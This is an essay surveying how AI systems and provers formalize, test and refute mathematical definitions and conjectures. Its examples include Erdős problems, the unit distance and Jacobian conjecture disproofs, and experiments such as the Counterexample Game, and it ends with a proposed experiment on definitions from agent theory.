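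Some bias also runs in the opposite direction, because an author who formalizes a draft and quietly repairs a definition has no reason to mention the broken version. Garg suspects that small errors are so common in published papers that reporting all of them would overwhelm the field with corrections. Formalizations may therefore improve more definitions than the literature records, though presumably in small ways.

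Garg's library comes closest to a fair sample, since nobody chose its 14 papers because they looked wrong. Garg is an author of eight of them and picked the classic papers largely from winners of an award for lasting influence. Garg's list records corrected hypotheses, bounds and wording, but no changed definitions. Zero out of 14 is still compatible with a true rate of changed definitions of almost one in five. Garg also set at least one paper aside until a stronger model is available, and a paper with a broken definition might well be among those whose formalization stalls.

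People had reviewed only 10 of the library's 293 translated statements, and an AI model had judged the rest. Garg could not tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, matched the usual one.

A better sample would be affordable. Garg's AI usage would have cost about $16,000 at list prices for 13 papers and about five more in progress, or roughly $900 per paper. Someone could list 20 definitions from agent theory in advance, formalize each with a theorem it should support, and publish every outcome, including the uninteresting ones.

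Such a sample might well contain more changed concepts than Garg's did. The definitions that survived here, of schemes and of rational preference, had been in use for more than half a century before anyone formalized them in Lean. The two that produced contradictions came from theories that one person had largely built alone, and both theories' claims cover all properties, including degenerate ones that nobody had in mind. Agent theory is young, and many of its definitions also refer to all possible policies, environments or reward functions.

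## What AI systems found on open mathematical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI system on several hundred open problems, and most of its correct answers solved the problems as written but not as intended. In 2026, other AI systems refuted two conjectures that had stood for about eighty years. The unintended solutions are the better guide to what would happen in agent theory, because they came from faults in how people had stated the problems.

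### Correct answers to the wrong question

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has a component that checks them. DeepMind ran it on the 700 problems the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 212 answers passed the system's own check. Mathematicians then graded those answers.

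| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct and to the point | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

About four in five of the 63 correct answers therefore did not solve the intended problem. Of the 13 that did, nine were to problems already solved in the literature, and four seemed to be new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up, and a problem listed as open on the site may already have been solved.

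Most of the misdirected answers arose because nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, so it often worked with a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition. A stronger model would presumably make fewer outright mistakes, but it might be even better at finding loopholes. For Feng and colleagues, the slowest part of the project was checking whether each correct solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question.

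A misdirected answer can rely on difficult mathematics, so a search for suspiciously easy proofs would have missed the one to Erdős problem 75. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For an infinite graph this number can be infinite, such as ℵ₁, the next infinite size after that of the set of whole numbers. The problem asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours even though every large finite piece of it contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia solved this version with a difficult theorem from 2020. After consulting outside experts, the team learned that the graph was also supposed to have only ℵ₁ points. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in 1982 but not in a 1995 paper, and the website had accurately copied the 1995 version.

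### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 the prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of three numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, one that does so in base 4 and one in base 7. The full problem covers every set of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1.

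A number with only 0s and 1s in base 3 is a sum of different powers of 3. The question is therefore which totals one can make by adding terms from the lists 1, 3, 9, …; 1, 4, 16, …; and 1, 7, 49, …, using each term in each list at most once.

1. Put the pieces in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and so on. Suppose the pieces so far make every total from 0 to s. If the next piece x is at most s + 1, then including it gives every total from 0 to s + x.
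2. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power not yet used. The earlier powers add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). Since dᵐ is at least x, this is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Over the three bases, s is therefore at least (x − 1)(½ + ⅓ + ⅙) = x − 1. So x is at most s + 1, and the process never gets stuck.

This makes every whole number, not just the large ones. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom compared the problem to a competition question in difficulty and explained that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three co-authors. It does not allow the piece 1, as the Lean statements on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* show. Without that piece, step 3 guarantees only that s is at least x − 4 for the bases 3, 4 and 7, which is three less than the proof needs. The short proof thus shows that allowing the piece 1 is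 what makes the other version easier.

Bloom speculated that Erdős meant the harder version and miswrote it in 1997, but found it odd that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument. Kevin Buzzard first responded in the same discussion that somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm the Lean statement before everyone got excited. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

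### What provers exposed in a library of conjectures

That Lean statement came from a collection that Google DeepMind started and outside mathematicians help maintain. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection, which holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. The maintainers regularly run provers on it and mostly find misformalizations when they inspect the results.

Erdős problem 918 asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ points, together with the lines between them, have chromatic number at most ℵ₀. A draft in Lean said "equal to ℵ₀", following one of Erdős's own papers, and the prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution. If any ℵ₁ points of such a graph are coloured with ℵ₀ colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ points. These points have no lines between them, so their chromatic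 number is 1 instead of ℵ₀. No graph can therefore meet the condition as drafted. The argument no longer works once "at most" is restored.

Some definitions in the collection failed because of how Lean represents mathematical objects. In Lean's library, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so a definition that required every coefficient to be odd applied to no polynomial.

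Another definition concerned groups, which we can think of as systems of moves that one can combine and undo. A group has polynomial growth if the number of positions within n moves of the start is at most C·nᵈ, for some constants C and d. The integers are a standard example, since up to n steps of +1 or −1 can reach 2n + 1 positions, which is at most 3n when n is at least 1. But the Lean definition also applied the bound at n = 0, where the start is the only reachable position and C·0ᵈ is zero unless d = 0. This forced d to be 0, which made the bound a constant, so only finite groups qualified. The maintainers fixed the definition by requiring the bound only for n > 0.

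By the time of the paper they had fixed 291 misformalizations.

| Source of the fault | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 | 87% |
| Conventions left unstated in the original text | 23 | 8% |
| Wording of the original text | 16 | 5% |

Only about 13% of the fixes therefore concerned the informal mathematics, and both people and provers found them. Some of these fixes improved the published problem. Problem 978, for example, asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by any large power of a prime. The problem gained new conditions after several attempts to formalize it. One of them excludes polynomials for which the answer is obviously no because all their values are divisible by the same large power of a prime.

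The maintainers also ask contributors to test every new definition by proving small facts about it, and the collection now has 2,144 of these tests. A test that the whole numbers have polynomial growth would have exposed the faulty definition immediately.

### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose we place n points in a plane and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n. Because 5² = 3² + 4², two points are 1 apart if they are separated by five steps along a row or column, or by three steps one way and four the other, so most points have 12 such neighbours. Finer grids can give more pairs, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that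 for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

The OpenAI model that refuted the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 produced arrangements of n points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof, then comment on the result individually. The grid can be treated as the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The obvious generalization replaces these with one richer number system and uses more and more primes to create equal distances. Will Sawin explains that this only recovers Erdős's bound, whichever number system one picks, so it does not suggest that changing the system helps. The model instead kept the set of primes fixed and used an infinite sequence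 of larger and larger number systems.

In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) reports that Sawin soon raised it to 1.014114. The best proven upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean formalization of the disproof, which takes two older theorems as given.

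Mathematicians could probably have found this counterexample themselves. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who commented on it had been assembled to look for one, they would have succeeded in about the time they spent studying the model's answer. But nobody had a reason to look, since most people believed Erdős's conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and thought of using ever larger number systems, but found the idea "very scary". Arul Shankar noticed that the model's recorded reasoning consists mostly of attempts to refute the conjecture. This supports the claim that machines find counterexamples faster than people do, although the model had an advantage here partly because it looked for one when most mathematicians did not.

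### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much it magnifies tiny volumes there. If the determinant is not zero, the map is one-to-one near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. If the conjecture is true, a polynomial map that is one-to-one near every point is also one-to-one overall.

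Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Because the map sends three points to the same place, it has no inverse.

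Others had verified the result by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the determinant and the three points in Isabelle. They also obtained counterexamples in every dimension above three by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. A Lean proof refuted the statement of the conjecture that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. This refutation is better evidence than one of a statement written afterwards, because nobody could have adjusted the earlier statement to fit the counterexample.

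### Why the example works

At first sight, the map looks like an extraordinary coincidence. The determinant of a map this complicated could contain over a thousand terms involving x, y or z, and every one of them cancels. Two days after the announcement, Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which builds the map from an operation familiar from school, multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. One cubic can arise in three ways:

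(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = (t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2).

The cubic alone doesn't determine which of its three roots came from L, so the operation is three-to-one. But if we start from a known L and Q, whose roots differ, and change both very slightly, the roots of the cubic also move slightly, and we can still tell which one belongs to L. The operation is therefore one-to-one near the starting pair but not overall, provided we rule out trivial changes such as doubling L and halving Q.

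L and Q have five coefficients in total, two for L and three for Q, which is two too many for a map in three dimensions. Tao removes one degree of freedom with an equation that keeps the root of L away from those of Q and also rules out the trivial changes. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another. The remaining pairs of L and Q form a curved three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space. A counterexample requires polynomial formulas that convert this set to ordinary three-dimensional space and back. Such formulas exist for only one of the three essentially different ways to impose the second restriction, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why that one works.

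Other mathematicians found different explanations. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with a geometric one, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. A typical point can lie on several tangent lines, so the map reaches it several times. Gao extends this to every dimension above two and builds maps that reach a typical point as many times as one likes. Arno van den Essen, who published a book on the conjecture in 2000, gives another route in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

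### Did any definition change?

Neither disproof changed any definitions, including those of "distance" and "polynomial map", and nobody seems to have argued that Alpöge's map should be excluded as pathological. For unit distances, the question is now where the true exponent lies between 1.014 and 4/3.

The obvious correction to the Jacobian conjecture is to restrict it to two dimensions, where it remains open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) remarks that experts mostly care about that case. Lakatos would call this restriction exception-barring, because it is based on which dimensions have known counterexamples, not on a proof.

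An older correction shows how such restrictions can exclude a known counterexample without identifying what goes wrong in general. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the map x + x² has derivative 1 but sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Mathematicians therefore added a condition for number systems of this kind, which modulo 2 requires the map's degree to be odd. The degree is roughly the number of points that share a typical image, which is 2 for x + x². Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, modified the new map to work modulo 2. The modified map has degree 3, so it meets the extra condition, but it still isn't one-to-one.

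A better condition might come from studying the counterexamples together. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) begins this work by proving several properties that every counterexample must have. If one of these properties is easy to test for, a corrected theorem could assume that the map lacks it, and mathematicians might then have a new concept worth naming. The paper keeps the usual name, Keller map, for a polynomial map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant.

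### Does a machine's answer bypass understanding?

David Bessis and others object that mathematics is the understanding people gain by proving things, and that a machine's answer bypasses it. For these two conjectures, the machine's answer prompted people to look for that understanding. Tao and Speyer explained the Jacobian example within four days of its announcement. The mathematicians who studied the unit distance disproof shortened it and improved the bound, and Sawin worked out why the same idea faces serious obstacles in two related problems.

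The objection still has some force. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Bloom answers "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the disproof taught us anything new about the problem. It showed that number theory is more useful in discrete geometry than people suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Timothy Gowers first misheard the news as a proof and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. These comments suggest that we often learn less from counterexamples than from proofs, whether a person or an AI finds them.

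Both counterexamples were also famous and short enough for people to study. Victor Wang notes that participants might have been less willing to check the unit distance argument if it had been longer. OpenAI has since released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half were unverified at release. Most of these manuscripts will not receive commentaries from nine mathematicians. A counterexample to a new definition in agent theory would also have few readers, but the person who proposed the definition would have a strong reason to understand it. The counterexample would often be small, too, like the example of an unfired gun that refuted a definition of causation.

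### From exact conjectures to disputed concepts

The two disproofs needed no judgement about what the conjectures meant. A machine could refute an exact mathematical claim about agents in the same way, as the numerical search did for resampling, but a person would still have to judge whether a strange object that satisfies a definition of "agent" should count as one.

The Erdős problems are closer to that situation, but people could recognize the misdirected answers by consulting an earlier paper, the website's conventions or an expert who knew why the question mattered. In agent theory, there may be nothing to consult about a newly proposed definition except its author's intentions. It would therefore help if authors settled their test cases, and had somebody else read the formal statement, before running a prover. Otherwise they will be tempted to decide what they meant after seeing the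 prover's results.

Trying to disprove popular beliefs carries over more easily to agent theory. Agent theorists can use a prover to try to prove the negation of a claim they are confident about. This takes little effort, and such claims may be the ones people are least likely to test themselves.

In a footnote to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Gowers guesses that AI will soon also become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. If so, AI systems will propose definitions of agency as well as test them, and researchers will have many more candidates to judge.

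## Experiments on cycles of definition and refutation

An AI system that both proposes and tests definitions has to state a definition or conjecture, find a counterexample, and make a repair worth keeping. Researchers have built programs that attempt parts of this cycle since at least the 1970s. The programs have done best where software could check whether a counterexample was real.

### Early programs modelled on Lakatos

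Simon Colton's program HR, published in 2000, invents mathematical concepts by applying a few fixed rules to concepts it already has. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern successor with similar rules. Suppose such a program starts with "a divides b". One rule counts the objects that meet a condition, which gives the number of divisors of b. Another rule fixes a value, and setting the number of divisors to two gives the definition of a prime number.

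Alison Pease and Colton then used HR in a program called TM, which repairs false conjectures by methods taken from Lakatos. One of its examples is the false conjecture that all groups are commutative. (A group is commutative if the order in which one combines its moves never matters.)

1. The model finder Mace produces small groups, some commutative and some not.
2. HR looks for a concept that covers only groups for which the conjecture holds, such as groups in which every move undoes itself.
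3. The prover Otter tries to prove the conjecture for those groups alone.

The proof succeeds here. If every move undoes itself, so does the combined move "x then y", so "x then y" is the same as "y then x". Colton and Pease tested TM on 98 false conjectures from a standard library of problems for theorem provers, and counted meaningful repairs for 81 of them. TM's method is mostly what Lakatos called exception-barring, because it gets the new condition from sorting examples rather than from a step in a failed proof. Pease later had several copies of HR, each with different examples, exchange messages about how to treat a counterexample.

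### The Counterexample Game

Otter has no equivalent for everyday concepts. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether language models can improve definitions of such concepts through a game that philosophy students play. One player defines a word, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition.

The experiment used ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "expert", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition of each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One instance of a language model then described a realistic case that the definition would get wrong. Another instance revised the definition, with instructions not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The cycle then repeated with the revised definition.

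Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles in 120 chains of ten rounds each. In another 120 chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Together these chains contain 7,200 cycles. The models received the whole history in half of them and only the current definition in the other half. This made almost no difference to the quality of the counterexamples.

The chain for "game" began like this:

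1. The starting definition was "A game is an activity done for fun."
2. The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five human raters accepted this counterexample, and so did Opus 4.5 as a judge.
3. A model revised the definition.
4. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the revised definition apparently excluded. Four of the five human raters rejected it, because they did not think that such play is a game. Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

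If the four raters are right, the revised definition correctly excluded make-believe, and including it would make the definition worse. But the reviser's task was to change the definition, not to decide whether the counterexample was sound.

### How reliable was the judge?

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the Opus chains, three for each concept, without knowing which round each came from. On average they judged 32% valid, while Opus judged 60% of the same counterexamples valid.

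The five people made 300 ratings in all, and 108 disagreed with Opus. In 96 of those, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. These figures imply that human raters agreed with only 47% of Opus's acceptances but 90% of its rejections. Opus would therefore be useful for filtering out bad counterexamples, but someone would still have to read the ones it accepted.

The human raters also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of human raters and 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. Opus and the raters also tended to rate the same counterexamples as important. Opus seems to have judged roughly the same cases to be better, but with a much lower threshold for accepting them.

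### Longer definitions that were no better

Opus also rated the definitions and counterexamples in the 50-round chains.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterexamples judged valid | 48% | 9% |

The accuracy ratings rose a little over the first two revisions and then stayed flat, so better definitions do not seem to explain the fall in valid counterexamples. The definitions increasingly became lists of special cases, although the instructions forbade mere lists of exceptions. The Opus chains were shorter but showed the same decline in validity, from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% in the last five rounds.

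Some conditions also appeared and disappeared between rounds. Whether the definition required an expert to understand principles, and not just know a lot, changed about four times in each ten-round chain. The condition that forgiving someone means giving up resentment changed much less often.

Drucker and Mahowald suggest that many revisions addressed nonexistent problems. In the mixed chains, Opus judged only 21% of counterexamples valid, so about four revisions in five responded to a case that the definition already handled or that made no sense. The true proportion is probably higher, because Opus was a lenient judge. Such a revision can easily add a clause without correcting anything. The models may also have treated length as a sign of quality, a known bias in language models.

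The experiment had no human players for comparison, and people who had to make 50 quick revisions might also produce bloated definitions. Philosophers do make progress over longer periods, and Drucker and Mahowald cite work on causation as an example. Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause ruled out a faulty step in the reasoning, whereas the models had only counterexamples to work from.

Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and newer models may judge counterexamples better. That would reduce needless revisions, but it would not by itself give the reviser a reason to choose one repair over another.

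### A conjecturer and a sceptic

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) did give their system such a reason, by rewarding it for statements that a prover could prove. They took their test from Lakatos's own example. Euler's quantity V − E + F is 2 for a cube but 0 for a picture frame. Poincaré explained the difference with homology, which describes a surface by three numbers:

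- b₀ is the number of separate pieces.
- b₁ is the number of independent loops that do not bound any part of the surface.
- b₂ is the number of hollows that the surface encloses.

A cube has b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. The frame has the same b₀ and b₂, but its b₁ is 2 because one loop runs around the hole and another around a bar. Poincaré showed that V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂. The task was to find both sides of this equation and prove a statement relating them, given only data about surfaces and some linear algebra.

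The system has two agents trained by trial and reward. They play against each other in episodes of up to 50 steps, each of which works as follows.

1. The sceptical agent sets how much weight each surface in the data carries. It can, for example, give weight to doughnut shapes after the other agent has found a formula that fits only spheres.
2. The conjecturing agent chooses the settings of a program that fits formulas to data. The program looks for equations that hold on the weighted surfaces and joins them with "and", "not" and "implies".
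3. Another program translates the result into Lean, and a prover tries to prove it.
4. If there is a proof, and the statement passes some simple checks for triviality, the episode ends. The conjecturing agent then gets its largest reward and the sceptical agent an equal penalty. Otherwise the conjecturing agent gets a small reward for a longer statement, and they continue.

The sceptical agent never constructs a counterexample. It only chooses among surfaces that the researchers supplied.

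Aggarwal and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows how often each version came up with V − E + F and with b₁ when the data contained only spheres and doughnut shapes.

| Version | V − E + F | b₁ | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provability | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
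| Noisy provability score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Formula fitting with random settings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Formula fitting alone found neither quantity in 750 statements. Among the other versions, removing a component made almost no difference to how often the system found V − E + F, which one can find by spotting a pattern in the data. It made a larger difference for b₁, which the system found over 40% less often without the reward for provability. The sceptical agent's effect on b₁ is less certain because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only the full system completed the task on this data.

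With a noisy provability score, the system found both quantities less often than with no reward for provability. The comparison is imperfect because this version also had a lower threshold for success, but it suggests that an unreliable check can be worse than none, as may have been the case in the Counterexample Game.

### How much the data gave away

The researchers described each surface by two tables of numbers, one recording which corners lie on which edges and the other which edges lie on which faces. They also gave the system each table's size, its rank (the number of independent columns) and its nullity (the number of columns minus the rank). Let r₁ and n₁ be the rank and nullity of the corner table, and r₂ and n₂ those of the edge table. Then

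b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = n₁ − r₂ and b₂ = n₂.

For a triangular pyramid, V = 4, E = 6 and F = 4, with r₁ = 3, n₁ = 3, r₂ = 3 and n₂ = 1. This gives b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, as it should. The corner table has one column for each edge, so E = r₁ + n₁, and similarly F = r₂ + n₂. Poincaré's equation follows immediately:

V − E + F = (b₀ + r₁) − (r₁ + n₁) + (r₂ + n₂) = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

The system therefore received b₂ directly and could get each of the other two numbers with one subtraction. For mathematicians, the hard part was realizing that tables like these, and their ranks, were the right things to study. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to control for. They believe the result essentially meets a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who had asked whether an AI system given Euclid's axioms would rediscover the Euler characteristic, V − E + F. That seems too generous,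 because a system that started from Euclid's axioms would have to invent the tables itself.

The theorems were also weaker than Euler's. For spheres and doughnut shapes, the system proved that if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F is not 0, whereas Euler's formula gives 2. Only one of the nine statements the paper lists contains "V − E + F = 2", and it is vacuous because it assumes both b₁ = 0 and b₁ = 2.

When the data included several surfaces taken together, the system proved that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁, which follows from Poincaré's equation. The result applies, for example, to a sphere and a doughnut side by side, for which all four quantities are 2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback from proofs helps a system pick useful combinations of quantities it already has. It provides much less evidence about whether a system could invent those quantities.

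### Returning counterexamples to the data

Pastorek's AutoGraphForge conjectures inequalities about graphs. When a graph refutes an inequality, the program adds the graph to its data and fits new inequalities to the enlarged collection, rather than patching the refuted inequality.

Pastorek ran five copies of the program, each assigned nine graph properties and all starting from the same 2,860 graphs. Together they added 2,928 counterexamples in the first round, 373 in the second and 55 in the third. Four copies stopped after finding nothing new in their fifth round, and the other stopped after nine rounds.

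This left 8,281 conjectures that the copies could not refute with their own graphs. When Pastorek combined the results, however, graphs found by one copy refuted 1,413 conjectures, about one in six, that had survived in another. After he removed duplicates, 6,522 remained. A cycle may therefore stop producing counterexamples even though a different search could still find some.

Programs that fit inequalities can also produce conjectures like the 95-word definitions. One might be the bound 0.31Δ + 0.42ν − 0.07m + 1.8, where the letters stand for graph properties and the constants merely fit the examples. AutoGraphForge limits this by discarding any conjecture if another is always at least as strong and sometimes stronger. The Counterexample Game had no such step, so a bad clause stayed in a definition until a later revision happened to remove it.

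The surviving conjectures vary in quality. Pastorek classified the 100 that gave exact values for the most graphs. Of these, 49 were known results, two followed from stronger conjectures on the list, and one included an unnecessary condition. Pastorek knew of no objection to the remaining 48.

Two survivors turned out to have short proofs. One is that the annihilation number of a regular graph is never larger than the number of edges needed to cover every point. In a regular graph, all n points have the same number of edges, r, so there are rn/2 edges in total. The annihilation number of a graph is the largest k for which the k smallest edge counts add up to no more than the total number of edges. In a regular graph, this means kr is at most rn/2, so k is at most n/2. Covering every point takes at least n/2 edges, because each edge touches only two points. Pastorek calls neither result deep,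 and had not yet run the system's provers on the other survivors.

### Training models to disprove statements

The models in the Counterexample Game had no special training in finding counterexamples. Li and colleagues trained two small models to find them in Lean, using theorems from which they had deleted an assumption. Rewarding only correct counterexamples gave the models little to learn from, because they found few at first, so Li and colleagues added partial credit.

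If "greater than 2" is deleted from the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, a counterexample must be an even prime that fails the deleted condition. A model therefore earns 80% of the reward for proving that its number is an even prime and 20% for proving that it is not greater than 2. Models trained with this partial credit solved about 49% of a set of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% for models trained without it.

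They were then tested on 1,058 problems drawn from textbooks of counterexamples and solved 222 on the first attempt. The best of the other provers tested, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127. With nine attempts, they solved 302 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 224. Some of the problems are faulty, so these scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would succeed.

A harder test, closer to what agent theorists need, consists of 3,000 unprovable statements that arose when a program mistranslated correct theorems into Lean. The trained models refuted 174 on the first attempt and 313 within nine attempts, only about one in ten. But the underlying models had only seven and eight billion parameters, and much larger systems refuted famous conjectures in 2026.

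People still had to state correctly what the checker should check. Li and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out an error in their formulation of what a counterexample must satisfy. Lean also accepts any valid proof that a counterexample exists, even if the proof uses a different object from the one the model proposed, so a wrong guess can earn a reward.

### Can a program learn which concepts are interesting?

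A prover can confirm that a statement is true but not that it is worth having. To judge worth, HR scored concepts with hand-written measures, such as how few steps they took to construct. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a language model write short scoring programs, test them, and repeatedly rewrite the best ones.

Each scoring program guided a system for 60 seconds as it invented concepts in number theory. The program's score was the number of items the system found out of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems taken from a textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, a system that chose at random found 4.4 on average. The guided system found 8.6 with the best of HR's measures and between 22 and 24 with the best evolved programs, though results varied considerably from run to run. The concepts it found included powers and prime numbers.

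The evolved programs still rated the concept of equality too highly, which led to many redundant or vacuous statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues also found that the system had trouble reaching the conjectures on the list, perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than a definition.

The method depends on the textbook list because it selects the programs that best recover what people had already found interesting. Agent theory has no comparable list of established concepts, so a program trained this way would have to use a standard of interestingness learned from another field.

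### What formal definitions would settle

The systems of Colton and Pease, Aggarwal and colleagues, Pastorek, and Li and colleagues use calculation or proof to decide whether a statement holds, while the Counterexample Game relies on somebody's judgment. Definitions in agent theory fall between the two, and three disputes from the Counterexample Game show which disagreements a formal definition would remove.

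One definition of "neighbor" required people to live close to each other. The proposed counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. The raters and Opus rejected the counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside. A formal definition would state a distance or a rule for calculating one, so a computer could determine whether the family met it.

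One definition of "to accuse" was to say that someone did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother telling a child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, and a fourth thought the definition handled it correctly. The fifth pointed out that the definition was ambiguous, since it could require either that the act be wrong or that the speaker say it was wrong. The author would have to choose one of these readings to formalize the definition.

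In the dispute about make-believe, by contrast, everyone could agree that the definition excluded play without rules and still disagree about whether such play is a game. Formalizing the definition would not settle this disagreement, just as formalizing a definition of a goal does not settle whether a night watchman who patrols between two rooms has one.

For a formal definition of agency, a program could therefore discard every proposed counterexample based on a misreading of the definition, and people would judge only the rest. The work saved would depend on how many bad counterexamples are misreadings, and the published totals from the Counterexample Game do not count these separately.

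Repairs to a definition are easier to check if researchers require the definition to support a particular theorem. A prover can then test each repair, and a failed proof step can suggest what to change. Natural latents come with such a theorem, but the bottle-cap definition of an optimizer does not, so a cycle of repairs to it would probably resemble the Counterexample Game.

### The missing experiment

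Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs the whole cycle of definition and refutation on definitions from agent theory. Such an experiment could start with about 20 formal definitions, such as the 2001 definition of an actual cause and the versions of "goal-directed" for a world with two states. A model would propose each counterexample as a formal object, and a program would calculate how the definition classifies it. People who did not know where the object came from would then judge whether that classification was wrong. Another model would either repair the definition or reject the counterexample.

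The most informative comparison would use two groups of chains. In the first, the repairing model would see only the counterexample. In the second, it would also see a theorem that the definition is meant to support and the point where the proof fails. Before starting, the researchers would set aside cases hidden from the models, then score every version of a definition on its length and how accurately it classifies those cases. If Lakatos was right that examining where a proof fails helps improve definitions, the second group should end with shorter definitions that classify more of the hidden cases correctly. If both groups produce long lists of exceptions, faster refutation alone is unlikely to improve definitions in agent theory.

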